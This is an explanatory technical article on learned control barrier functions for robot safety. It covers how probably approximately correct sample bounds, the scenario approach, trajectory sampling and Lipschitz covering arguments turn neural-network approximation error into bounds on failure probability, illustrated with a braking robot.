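# Probably approximately correct safety bounds for learned barrier functions: from network approximation error to failure probability

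## What is a barrier function, and why learn one?

A control barrier function takes the state of a machine and returns a number that is zero or positive where the controller can keep the machine safe, and negative elsewhere. At every control step, the controller may choose only actions that keep the number from going negative. Engineers use these functions to keep cars at a following distance, walking robots on their footholds and robot arms away from people. An engineer can write the function down for a simple machine, but for a complicated one, researchers train a neural network to approximate it, and the network makes errors. Probably approximately correct (PAC) safety bounds, named after a branch of learning theory, are meant to convert those errors into a probability of failure.

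*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the mathematics of barrier functions to the 1940s, when Nagumo worked out the conditions under which a system that starts inside a set must stay there. In the 2000s, researchers who verified computer-controlled systems arrived at much the same conditions under the name "barrier certificates", and versions for systems with a controllable input followed. Several of those versions required the barrier never to decrease, which is stricter than safety needs. The modern form lets the barrier decrease, but more and more slowly as it nears zero.

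### The barrier condition

The state x lists the quantities a model needs to predict what the machine does next, such as positions and velocities. The input u is what the controller can choose, such as a braking force. A discrete-time model xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) gives the state one control step later. The safe set consists of the states where h(x) ≥ 0, and h is called the barrier function. The set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves.

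Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give the discrete-time condition, with α where this text has κ. At every state in the safe set, some input must achieve

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ κ·h(xₖ), with κ between 0 and 1.

The proof that this keeps h non-negative takes two lines:

If h(xₖ) ≥ 0, then h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ κ·h(xₖ) ≥ 0.

Repeating the step from k = 0 gives h(xₖ) ≥ κᵏ·h(x₀) ≥ 0 for every k.

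Safety at every future step therefore reduces to a one-step check, provided that the controller can pass it every time. The constant κ sets how fast the machine may use up its margin. At κ = 0.9, it may lose up to a tenth of the remaining margin at each step; at κ = 0, it may lose all of it in one step but may not go below zero. Many papers write the same condition with γ = 1 − κ, and some reverse the sign of h so that negative means safe. The argument covers only the sampled instants, so the machine's behavior between control steps needs a separate analysis.

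### A robot that has to stop in time

Take a robot that moves in a straight line towards a person who is standing still. The distance between them is d, the closing speed is v, the hardest braking available is a, and the robot must never come nearer than d₀. The obvious candidate is h = d − d₀, and it fails. Let d₀ = 0.3 m and a = 2 m/s². A robot 0.35 m away and moving at 1 m/s scores +0.05, but it needs v²/(2a) = 0.25 m to stop, so it comes to rest 0.10 m from the person. Subtracting the stopping distance repairs the function:

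h = d − d₀ − v²/(2a).

At 1 m/s, h is non-negative only if d ≥ 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 m. At 2 m/s, the stopping distance is four times as long, so d must be at least 1.3 m.

This h satisfies the barrier condition. During a step of length Δt under full braking, the distance and the stopping distance both shrink by vΔt − aΔt²/2, so h does not change. Since h is non-negative in the safe set, its unchanged value is at least κ·h. The robot therefore has at least one permissible input anywhere in the safe set, namely full braking.

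This is a special case of a general method that Ames and colleagues describe. The designer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, follows it forward from the present state, and defines h as the smallest clearance along the way. Under mild conditions, h is a valid barrier, and its safe set lies inside the set of states the designer originally wanted to allow. If the manoeuvre is full braking and the clearance is d − d₀, the clearance is smallest at standstill, which gives the formula above.

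### Filters and planners

A separate controller proposes an input to complete the robot's task, and a safety filter uses the barrier function h to correct it. The filter looks for the input u closest to the proposal, usually in squared distance, among those that satisfy h(f(x, u)) ≥ κ·h(x). If the proposal already satisfies this condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the robot is 0.60 m away at 1 m/s, so that h = 0.05, and the task controller's command would keep that speed for the next 0.1 s, bringing the robot to 0.50 m with h = −0.05. With κ = 0.8, the filter must keep the next value of h at or above 0.04, which requires braking at about 1.78 m/s² or more. With κ = 0, the next value only has to be nonnegative, so 0.95 m/s² is enough, but the robot then has no margin left and must brake at the full 2 m/s² from the next step on. κ also affects when the filter first acts. At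 this speed, the κ = 0.8 filter starts to brake at 1.05 m and the κ = 0 filter at 0.65 m. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses this parameter to adjust the filter between permissive, last-moment checks and damped, early intervention. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the standard filter minimises the present correction without accounting for the corrections it will force later.

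In continuous time, for a common class of dynamics and without input limits, the filter is a small quadratic program with a closed-form solution. The discrete-time version is often harder to solve. Cosner and colleagues note that it need not be convex and may have no solution, in which case a designer can add a slack variable but must account for its effect on safety. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) reports that many engineers therefore run the continuous-time filter at discrete instants, where its guarantee is only approximate.

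Model predictive control (MPC) looks further ahead than a filter. At each step the controller uses its model to choose a sequence of inputs over a finite horizon, minimising a cost under constraints. It applies the first input, discards the rest, and plans again from the new state. If the horizon is too short, the controller can reach a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. If the robot at 0.60 m plans only 0.3 s ahead under the constraint d ≥ 0.3 m, holding 1 m/s is allowed because it ends at exactly 0.30 m. After one 0.1 s step, the robot is at 0.50 m, and even full braking would take it to 0.29 m within the horizon, which violates the constraint. Adding the barrier condition to the constraints, as *Safety Critical Model Predictive Control Using Discrete-Time Control Density Functions* (2025) does in its baseline formulation, rules out that first step. *Safe Control with Learned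 Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), a survey of neural certificates, describes a barrier as long-term behaviour compiled into a local property, and credits one-step controllers of this kind with control rates at least ten times those of robust MPC.

### Where hand-built barriers run out

The stopping-distance formula is available because the robot has one direction of travel and one constant braking limit. Even then, a standard method can miss it. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) uses the same dynamics, with a point that the controller can accelerate by at most 1 unit either way and that must not cross a wall. The usual construction for systems whose input acts on acceleration limits the speed towards the wall to α times the distance to it. The only valid choice is α = 0, which forbids any approach. With α = 1, for instance, the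 rule permits a speed of 3 at a distance of 3, but stopping from that speed takes a distance of 4.5. The true boundary is a curve, and this method can only produce a straight line.

This difficulty comes from input limits. If a motor could supply unlimited force, many simple candidates would work. Much published work ignores the limits for this reason, as So and colleagues observe. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) built barriers for cruise control and lane keeping, but listed as an open question how to design barriers under input constraints for systems like this one, where the input affects the safety constraint only through acceleration.

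A seven-jointed arm is much harder to handle, and nobody has a stopping-distance formula for one. Its state has fourteen numbers, an angle and a velocity for each joint. The gap between the arm and a person depends on all the angles through chains of sines and cosines, each motor has its own limit, and braking one joint pushes on the others.

Standard computational methods can find barriers for only some systems. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which solves for the largest set of states from which safe control is possible, normally works on a grid, and So and colleagues put its practical limit at about five dimensions. A grid with 100 points per dimension would need 10²⁸ points for the arm. Sum-of-squares programming, which searches for polynomial barriers by convex optimisation, also scales poorly and requires polynomial dynamics. Even a valid barrier may be overly conservative. *Safety with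 Agency* (2025) points out that a discrete-time barrier generally protects a smaller set than the largest one the robot could keep safe, so a poor design reduces the robot's working space.

### Training a network to be a barrier

Neural networks are a flexible family of functions to search. Training draws many states from the region of interest and adjusts the network's output ĥ to reduce the sum of three penalties. The first applies where ĥ is negative at a state labelled safe, and the second where ĥ is positive at a state labelled unsafe. The third applies where no permitted input achieves ĥ(next state) ≥ κ·ĥ(state), and equals the shortfall.

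The survey by Dawson and colleagues works through a continuous-time example, a satellite that must stay near a target without hitting it. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and trains on 100,000 sampled states. The two labelling penalties each have weight 100. The barrier-condition penalty has weight 1 and is the amount by which the safety filter would have to relax its constraint at each sampled state.

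Safe states are harder to label than unsafe ones, which can be identified from geometry alone. The robot at 0.35 m and 1 m/s still has clearance but can no longer avoid a collision, and if a designer marks that state safe, no valid barrier can bring all three penalties to zero. If the designer marks too few states safe, the network may certify a region too small to be useful. If the designer leaves out the safe labels entirely, training can reach zero loss with a function whose safe set is empty, as So and colleagues show. A reachability computation would provide the ideal labels, but it would also yield a barrier, making the network redundant.

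So and colleagues avoid this problem by doing without the labels. They run an existing controller from many starting states, record the worst value of the safety constraint along each run, and train a network to predict that value. This is the braking recipe with a learned predictor in place of the formula. They demonstrated the method in simulation on systems up to an F-16 jet model with 16 state dimensions, and on hardware with two quadcopters. They prove that the exact worst-value function is a barrier, but the proof does not cover the fitted network, which only approximates that function.

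That gap is general, because zero training loss means only that the conditions hold at the sampled states. The survey counts this as statistical evidence of validity, not proof. Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021) trained a related kind of certificate in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* and still found small violations on a sparse part of the state space. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues close the gap by requiring each condition to hold with a margin at densely spaced samples and limiting how sharply the function can change between them (a Lipschitz limit). Their result assumes that the designer knows the dynamics.

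### Three ways to end up too close

A controller can satisfy the learned condition at every step and still bring the robot within 0.3 m of the person. The braking example shows each possible cause of this failure separately.

The learned barrier ĥ may differ from h. Suppose ĥ is 0.05 m too high everywhere. The filter then accepts a distance of 0.50 m at 1 m/s, and the robot stops 0.25 m from the person even though its brakes and sensors work perfectly. The difference between ĥ and h is called approximation error, and better training can reduce it.

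The model of the dynamics may be wrong. Suppose the barrier is exact for a = 2 m/s², but a heavy payload reduces the real braking to 1.6 m/s². The stopping distance grows to about 0.31 m, and a robot that starts to brake at the approved 0.55 m stops at 0.24 m. More samples do not help, because the barrier-condition penalty uses the same wrong model to compute the next state. With enough data, the network converges on the correct barrier for a robot that brakes at 2 m/s². Dawson, Qin and colleagues warn that safety guarantees may not hold when the deployed system differs from the training model, so they train against a range of parameter values. If the model error has a known bound, a weaker guarantee is still possible. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves forward invariance for a slightly enlarged set, which includes some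 states where the barrier is negative.

The wheels also slip a little differently each time, and the range sensor's readings vary by a centimetre or two. This noise makes the next value of h random even when ĥ = h and the model is right on average. One response is to tighten the barrier condition until it withstands every disturbance up to a stated size. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this approach among its robust formulations. Cosner and colleagues object that designing for the worst disturbance makes a robot overcautious about rare events. They add that a guarantee for all future time can be impossible if the noise has no upper limit, so they ask instead how likely the system is to leave the safe set within a fixed number of steps.

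A test can easily miss some of these causes or fail to distinguish them. If we count violations of the barrier condition on states from a noise-free simulator that shares the controller's model, we measure only approximation error. The robot with the heavy payload could pass that test with no violations and still stop at 0.24 m.

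## What does a PAC guarantee say about a learned barrier?

An engineer can test a trained barrier ĥ on states not used in training. At each state, a program checks whether some permitted input meets the barrier condition for ĥ. If every state passes, the test is evidence about the untested states, and a PAC guarantee quantifies that evidence with two probabilities.

The violation level ε is an upper limit on how often the condition fails at a new state drawn from the same distribution as the tested ones. β is an upper limit on the chance that the sampled states happen to miss the failures and make a poor barrier look good. The full guarantee is that, with confidence at least 1 − β over the random sample, the probability of a violation at a new state is at most ε. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) matches "probably" to β and "approximately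 correct" to ε in the name that Leslie Valiant's 1984 work gave the field.

### A clean test of N states

Suppose training is over and ĥ is fixed. Let p be its true, unknown violation probability, and suppose the engineer tests N independent states.

The chance that all N states pass is (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is greater than ε, this chance is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN).

Requiring e^(−εN) ≤ β gives N ≥ ln(1/β)/ε.

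With ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/β) is 13.8155, so 13,816 states suffice. The formula contains neither the dimension of the state nor the size of the network, so N is the same for the braking robot and the seven-jointed arm. Lowering β to 10⁻⁹ raises N only to 20,724, whereas lowering ε to 10⁻⁴ with β still at 10⁻⁶ raises it to 138,156. If one of the 13,816 states fails, the corresponding binomial calculation still gives an ε of about 1.2 × 10⁻³ at the same confidence.

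β describes the test procedure and not any particular barrier. If a laboratory put a million barriers through this test, and every one of them truly failed at more than one state in a thousand, it would pass about one of them on average, or fewer.

The sampled states must be independent, but neighbouring states on the same run are correlated. A robot that logs 100 states on each of 139 runs has 13,900 states but only 139 independent draws. Samari and colleagues point out that independent sampling in practice requires a separate run for each sample, which is slow and disruptive on real equipment. They conclude that such methods mainly suit simulators. A simulator test that found no violations would still miss the effect of the heavy payload.

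### Why training states cannot double as test states

The derivation assumes that ĥ is fixed before the test states are drawn. But training chooses ĥ from an enormous family of networks because it does well on the training states. If the same N states are then used as the test, a network that memorises them passes all N tests even if it fails everywhere else.

A simple count gives the price of choosing after looking. Suppose the designer chooses among M candidate barriers. Each bad candidate has a chance of at most e^(−εN) of passing, so the chance that any bad candidate passes is at most M·e^(−εN), and the requirement becomes

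N ≥ (ln M + ln(1/β))/ε.

For 100 candidates, N is 18,421 states, which is manageable. But a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, like the satellite's, has nearly 70,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, there are about 2 to the power of 2.2 million possible networks, and N is roughly 1.5 billion.

Chebyshev's inequality applies to a single function, which must be chosen before seeing the data. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point to several earlier papers on data-driven barriers that apply it to a function selected using the data, and say that this needs additional justification. Their method, for systems with known dynamics and unknown noise, samples the disturbances and accounts for the selection with a measure of capacity, which replaces ln M with something smaller. One such measure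 is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of yes-or-no rules can label in every possible way. If the barrier is a weighted sum of m fixed functions, the VC dimension is at most m, however precisely the weights are stored.

Testing on held-out data is a simpler remedy. The designer sets 13,816 states aside, trains on the rest and tests once. This works for any network. But a designer who retrains after a failed test and reuses the same held-out states is selecting the network on those states too. Drawing 16,119 fresh states for each of up to ten attempts keeps the total chance of a false pass below 10⁻⁶. Conformal prediction also uses held-out data, but to set an error margin.

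### The scenario approach

In some training problems, only a handful of the samples determine the answer, and the remaining samples can then serve as a test. The scenario approach makes this precise for convex optimisation. It imposes one constraint per sampled state and solves for m decision variables. According to the version that Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, take from Campi and co-workers, the solution has violation probability at most ε with confidence 1 − β if

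N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + m).

The formula depends on m because at most m of the sampled constraints hold a convex optimum in place. Similarly, a marble in a bowl made of flat facets comes to rest against at most three of them, and removing any other facet doesn't move it. The other N − m samples had no influence on the solution, so they are a fair test of it. Nobody knows in advance which m samples will matter, so the argument multiplies the chance of a false pass, (1 − ε)^(N−m), by the number of ways to pick m samples from N. The published formula is a tidier version of this argument. For m = 50, with ε and β as before, it requires 127,632 states, about nine times as many as the held-out test, but those states are also the training data.

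Wu and colleagues apply the result to a black-box system, whose equations are unknown but whose next state can be obtained from a simulator or the machine itself. Their ĥ is a weighted sum of m fixed functions. They draw states uniformly from the allowed region and solve a linear program for the weights that minimizes λ subject to ĥ(next state) ≥ κ·ĥ(state) − λ at every sample. They accept the result only if λ is zero, then solve another linear program to enlarge the set S where ĥ is non-negative. Counting λ as a variable in addition to the m weights, they prove that at least a fraction 1 − ε/v of the states in S can stay in S for one step, where v is the share of the region that S fills. If ε is 10⁻³ and S fills a fifth of the region, the fraction is 99.5%.

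This one-step result needs no Lipschitz constant because it guarantees the condition only for a proportion of states. Many earlier barrier methods needed one to guarantee the condition at every state, including those between the samples. The sample count does not depend directly on the state dimension either, although m tends to grow with it. A general polynomial of degree four in the arm's 14 state variables has 3,060 coefficients, for which the formula requires more than six million sampled states.

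The paper describes the uniform distribution as a reference measure, a way of measuring volume, and says that it is not the distribution of states the machine visits. The paper also suggests reapplying the guarantee at each step for as long as the state stays in S. That does not give a probability for an actual run, because after one step the state is no longer uniformly distributed.

### Solving only for the last layer

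The scenario formula requires constraints that are convex in the decision variables. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) meets this condition by using functions that are affine in their coefficients. A neural network's output is not convex in its weights, but it is linear in the weights of its last layer. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) uses this linearity.

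They study stochastic differential equations, continuous-time models in which noise pushes the state at every instant. The system has to reach a target before it enters an unsafe region. Their certificate V is high where there is danger, so its sign is the reverse of a barrier function's. It must meet four conditions:

- V is non-negative everywhere.
- V is at most 1 at the starting states.
- V is at least some level ℓ in the unsafe region.
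- Outside the target and the unsafe region, V falls on average.

If a non-negative quantity starts at or below 1 and falls on average, it reaches ℓ with probability at most 1/ℓ. The system therefore has a probability of at least 1 − 1/ℓ of reaching the target before the quantity reaches ℓ. For ℓ = 20, this lower bound is 95%.

Ordinary training with penalties first produces a full network with two hidden layers. The method then freezes every layer except the last, which leaves V(x) = Σ θⱼφⱼ(x), where φⱼ is the output of the j-th neuron in the last hidden layer and θⱼ is its weight. The average rate of change of V is also linear in θ, so all four conditions at a sampled state become linear inequalities, and a linear program finds the θ that maximizes ℓ. In the largest example, the network has nearly 5,000 parameters, but the linear program has only 66 variables. The theorem requires N ≥ 2(ln(1/β)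 + d)/ε sampled states, where d is the number of last-layer parameters.

The linear program was necessary in every case study. When Kong and colleagues left the last layer as the first stage had trained it, at least one sampled state violated a condition. Using the linear program to set the last layer, they handled a ten-dimensional system in 94 seconds with a million sampled states. At confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, they report ε = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ and a success probability of 0.999994. Another method in the paper divides the state space into cells and proves the conditions in every cell. On a five-dimensional version of the system, it needed 342,208 cells and nearly 32 hours to certify 95%.

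For a pendulum with 17 last-layer parameters and 100,000 states, the theorem's formula gives ε = 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, while the paper reports 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The difference is probably not an error, because the formula simplifies an exact binomial expression that gives 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ for 18 variables (the last-layer parameters plus ℓ).

The success probability is harder to interpret because it holds only if the conditions are also true in the small set of states that ε leaves uncovered, a limitation stated in the paper. The theorem gives no way to combine 0.999994 and 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ into one probability of success. The size of the uncovered set is also measured under the sampling distribution, which puts a tenth of the samples in each of the starting, target and unsafe regions and the rest elsewhere. In ten dimensions, a cube with 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ of the volume has sides about two-fifths as long as the whole region's,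 so a set of that size could lie across the straight path from start to target.

### Failing states and failing runs

The braking robot shows how much a probability over states can differ from a probability over runs. Suppose the engineer draws test states uniformly, with distances from 0 to 5 m and speeds from 0 to 2 m/s. Suppose ĥ violates the barrier condition only in a patch with distances from 0.55 to 0.65 m and speeds from 0.95 to 1.05 m/s. The patch makes up 0.1 × 0.1/(5 × 2) = 10⁻³ of the sampled region, so ĥ meets the requirement ε = 10⁻³.

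Suppose the robot approaches the person at 1 m/s, with a control step of 0.1 s and the κ = 0 filter, which first has to brake at 0.65 m. The robot covers 0.1 m per step, so it lands in the patch once on every approach, even though only one state in a thousand violates the condition. A violation need not cause a collision, but the safety proof fails each time. A patch of the same size at a speed the robot never uses would do no harm.

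Drawing the test states from real runs would fix the mismatch for the controller that produced those runs. A controller that optimises against ĥ may visit different states. Even without that shift, turning a risk per step into a risk per run takes a further argument.

### Sampling whole runs

*Data-driven certificate synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2026) avoids the conversion by treating a complete run as one sample. Each run starts from a randomly drawn state and records every state the system visits over K steps under a fixed controller. ε then bounds the probability that a new run violates the certificate's conditions, and a run that satisfies them stays out of the unsafe set for all K steps.

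The certificate V is a neural network that must be at most zero at the starting states and positive in the unsafe set. At each step V may rise by less than 1/K of the gap between its highest starting value and its lowest unsafe value, so it cannot cross that gap in K steps. Training the whole network makes the problem non-convex, so the rule about m variables does not apply.

The proof for neural networks instead uses a compression set, a subset of the training runs that would have produced the same network on its own. Suppose 1,000 runs went into training and 20 of them suffice to reproduce the result. The other 980 then behave like test data, as the unused samples do in the convex case. If a new run that violates the certificate were added to the training set, the algorithm would have to return a different network, so the compression set would have to change. A theorem of Campi and Garatti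 bounds the probability of such a change in terms of the size C of the compression set, the number of runs N and β. The resulting ε is known only after training, and it is never below C/N.

The algorithm has to find a small compression set while it trains. It follows the gradient of the worst run in the current set. It switches to another run, and adds that run to the set, only if the run has a higher loss and its gradient points in a conflicting direction. If the loss is still positive at the end, an outer loop discards the whole compression set and trains again on the remaining runs, but every discarded run counts towards C. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) presents the general framework, which trains any data-driven algorithm on a growing, selected subset of the data and derives a guarantee from the selection.

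Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 runs and β = 10⁻⁵ in all the experiments below, and averaged the results over five repetitions. Their direct check counts the sampled runs that enter the unsafe set, without using the certificate.

| System | ε with certificate | Time | ε by direct check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional, always safe | 0.052 | 7,924 s | 0.018 | 7 s |
| Eight-dimensional, always safe | 0.019 | 0.27 s | 0.018 | 2.3 s |
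| Two-dimensional, some runs unsafe | 0.388 | 17,971 s | 0.042 | 3.2 s |

The eight-dimensional system was much easier than either of the two-dimensional ones. Its runs are probably easy to separate from the unsafe set, whereas the two-dimensional runs head towards the unsafe set before turning away. ε therefore depends more on the difficulty of the task than on the number of dimensions. The last row shows how much discarding loosens the bound. About 1.1% of new runs were actually unsafe, and the certificate's bound is 35 times that.

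The direct check gives a lower ε in all three cases, and on the two-dimensional systems it takes seconds instead of hours. Its bound could be even tighter, because the held-out formula gives ε ≈ 0.0115 from 1,000 clean runs at the same confidence if nobody adjusts the system after seeing the data. Anyone who only wants the failure probability of a finished controller therefore has little reason to train a certificate. The paper's case for training one is that a certificate is useful in itself and may later help to design controllers. However, a new controller would produce new runs, which the old sample would no longer represent.

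Rickard and colleagues also compare their method with a 2023 method by Nejati and co-workers, which samples pairs of a state and its successor. On a model of an electric motor, the pair method needed 257,149 pairs to give 99% confidence that every run is safe. The trajectory method needed 1,000 runs, each containing many such pairs, to give the same confidence that at most 1% of runs violate the certificate. The pair method's stronger guarantee requires a known Lipschitz constant, and the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with dimension. For a four-dimensional system, Rickard and colleagues calculate that 10¹⁹ pairs would give a guaranteed confidence of only 10⁻³⁰, whereas 1,000 runs gave them ε = 0.020 with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵. A companion paper, *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025), extends the trajectory method to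 continuous time and obtains ε = 0.015 from 1,000 runs of a jet-engine model. This extension does require Lipschitz constants, because a run can break the condition between two recorded instants.

Whole runs can also capture failures that single states cannot. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, label runs and parts of runs as safe or unsafe, and give the example of a vehicle whose average speed over some period must stay below a limit. They assume that the runs sampled in training represent the runs in deployment. This is a substantial assumption for a robot among people, although they call it trivial, and their own introduction lists a difference between training and deployment states among the obstacles to safe learning. The guarantee covers one distribution of starting states, one controller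 and one length of run.

The number of runs required is an obstacle on hardware. To certify a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ per run with β = 10⁻⁶, the robot must complete 13,816 independent runs without a failure. At half a minute each, these take 115 hours, and a change to the controller requires a new set of runs.

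## What does a limit on the network's Lipschitz constant add?

Even if all 13,816 tested states satisfy the barrier condition, a patch of untested states may violate it, because the test does not restrict how ĥ behaves between the tested states. A Lipschitz constant L restricts this behavior because it is the most a function's output can change per unit change in its input. If L is moderate and a state satisfies the condition by a margin, nearby states must satisfy it too. By testing enough closely spaced states, an engineer can prove the condition for the whole region, and the guarantee no longer includes the violation level ε. However, the number of test states needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the state.

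### From sample points to every state

Let q(x) = ĥ(next state) − κ·ĥ(x) be the amount by which the state x passes the barrier condition. The condition holds wherever q(x) ≥ 0. The covering argument makes three assumptions:

- At every sample point xᵢ, q(xᵢ) ≥ η for some margin η > 0.
- Every state in the region lies within a distance r of a sample point.
- q has Lipschitz constant L, and L·r ≤ η.

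For any state x, let xᵢ be the nearest sample point. Between the two, q falls by at most L·r, so

q(x) ≥ q(xᵢ) − L·r ≥ η − L·r ≥ 0.

The proof involves no randomness, so the points may form a grid or even be the states on which the network was trained. A bad network cannot pass by memorising them, because a function that passes at the sample points and fails between them would need a slope steeper than L.

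In 2020, Robey and colleagues applied this argument to control barrier functions learned from data. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021), Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, several of whom did the 2020 work, describe it as the first to give conditions that ensure a learned barrier is correct.

### The constant of the whole condition

L is the constant of q, which involves the dynamics as well as the network. Suppose the state moves by a distance s. The next state then moves by at most L_f·s, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. The first term of q changes by at most L_h·L_f·s, where L_h is the network's own constant, and the second by at most κ·L_h·s. Adding the two gives

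L ≤ L_h·(L_f + κ).

For the braking robot at speeds up to 2 m/s, the exact barrier has L_h ≈ 1.41 if a metre and a metre per second count as equal distances. Under full braking with a step of 0.1 s, L_f is about 1.05. With κ = 0.8, the bound on L is therefore about 2.6, nearly twice L_h.

The controller can make L_f infinite. If it switches from coasting to full braking at some threshold, two almost identical states on either side of the threshold have next speeds 0.2 m/s apart. Robey and colleagues avoid this by holding the input fixed around each sample. An expert's demonstration supplies an input that satisfies the barrier condition at xᵢ with a margin, and the proof shows that the same input still satisfies it at every state within r of xᵢ. This is enough because the condition requires only that some permitted input works at each state.

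In continuous time, the barrier condition contains the rate of change of ĥ, which is the gradient of ĥ multiplied by the velocity of the state. L therefore depends on how fast the gradient changes, which a limit on ĥ's Lipschitz constant does not control. For example, the common activation function max(0, x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. The covering argument for continuous time therefore needs smooth activation functions.

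Rescaling ĥ does not help, because halving every output of the network halves both L_h and the margin η. Only the ratio η/L matters, and it is the largest covering distance r for which the argument holds.

### The number of sample points

On a grid with spacing s in n dimensions, the states farthest from any grid point are the cell centres, at a distance of s√n/2. Setting this distance equal to r gives s = 2r/√n, the spacing in the grid formula of *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025). With L = 1 and η = 0.05, r is 0.05, and a grid over a cube with sides of length 1 needs the following numbers of points.

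| State dimensions | Points per axis | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 225 |
| 6 | 25 | 2.4 × 10⁸ |
| 12 | 35 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 14 | 38 | 1.3 × 10²² |

Twelve dimensions correspond to the positions and velocities of a six-jointed arm, and fourteen to those of the seven-jointed arm. At a billion checks per second, checking the twelve-dimensional grid would take 107 years. These figures also assume a small Lipschitz constant L. With L = 10, the six-dimensional grid grows to about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ points.

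Robey and colleagues acknowledge the exponential growth but argue that demonstrations reduce it in practice, because the designer only has to cover the part of the state space that the expert visited. This makes the region smaller but doesn't change the exponent.

The margin η can also be hard to obtain. With the exact braking barrier, full braking keeps h constant, so q is zero at the boundary, where h = 0, and no covering distance is small enough. The designer therefore has to give up some of the safe set. Suppose the robot can brake at 2 m/s², but the designer computes the stopping distance for 1.6 m/s². At 1 m/s, the required distance rises from 0.55 m to about 0.61 m, and one step of full braking raises h by 0.0225 m. The gain is smaller at lower speeds. If the robot can also back away, the smallest gain at the boundary is 0.002 m, at a speed of 0.16 m/s. With η = 0.002 and κ = 0.8,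 a uniform grid over distances up to 5 m and speeds up to 2 m/s needs about 11 million points, even though the robot has only two state variables.

### Holding a network to a chosen limit

The simplest way to bound L_h is to multiply the norms of the network's weight matrices. A matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and common activation functions have slopes no greater than 1. If a network with such activations has three weight matrices with norms of at most 2, L_h is at most 8. A designer can also build the limit into the network by dividing each weight matrix by its norm whenever the norm exceeds 1. L_h is then at most 1 regardless of how the network is trained, and multiplying the output by a positive constant c changes the limit to c.

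Robey and colleagues note that the product of norms is quite loose. It is calculated as if each layer stretched most in exactly the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Consider a network with two inputs whose first layer doubles one input and shrinks the other to a tenth, and whose second layer does the opposite and adds the results. The product of the norms is about 4, but the true constant is at most 0.28. Using the product would require about 200 times more grid points in two dimensions than with the true constant. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, gives a tighter bound by treating the neurons jointly. These constants also determine how strongly sensor noise moves ĥ and how far a planner must tighten its constraints.

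A limit on L_h also restricts what the network can represent. Suppose ĥ must be at least η at a state labelled safe and at most −η at a state labelled unsafe. Its output must then change by at least 2η between the two states, but it can change by at most L_h times the distance between them, so they must lie at least 2η/L_h apart. With L_h = 1 and η = 0.05, this minimum gap is 0.1, so for the braking robot at 1 m/s, if the last unsafe label is at 0.50 m, the first safe one must be at 0.60 m or farther. Robey and colleagues therefore drop the safe-label requirement for demonstrated states that lie too close to unsafe ones. Doubling the limit on L_h halves the minimum gap, but it also doubles the bound on L, and a six-dimensional grid then needs about 64 times as many points.

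### Training barriers to meet the conditions

Robey and colleagues start from an expert's recorded runs and cover the visited region with balls around the recorded states. They mark a thin layer around this region as unsafe, even where there is no obstacle, so that the certified set cannot extend beyond the data. Training then imposes the usual three conditions at the samples, each with a margin.

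They checked the conditions numerically on a two-dimensional system with demonstrations that filled a ring. The barrier was a weighted sum of 200 fixed cosine functions, which made the training problem convex. The covering distance was 0.0167 in the ring and 0.0333 in the layer around it, and the required margin in the barrier condition was 0.01. At a state that just meets this margin, q can therefore have a slope of at most 0.6. Every sampled state passed. However, the check used the slope at each sample as the local Lipschitz constant, whereas the theorem requires the largest slope in the ball around the sample. For a smooth function and a small ball the two are close, but the largest slope in the ball can exceed the slope at the sample.

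Robey and colleagues used a neural network for a harder task, keeping two simulated aircraft apart in a six-dimensional state space. The network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and was trained on controller runs with 400 starting states. A second version was trained on data from people who steered the aircraft in a video game. Both versions prevented a collision from every starting position shown, but this evidence comes from simulated flights, not the theorem. They knew of no general way to bound the Lipschitz constant of a network's gradient except by sampling after training.

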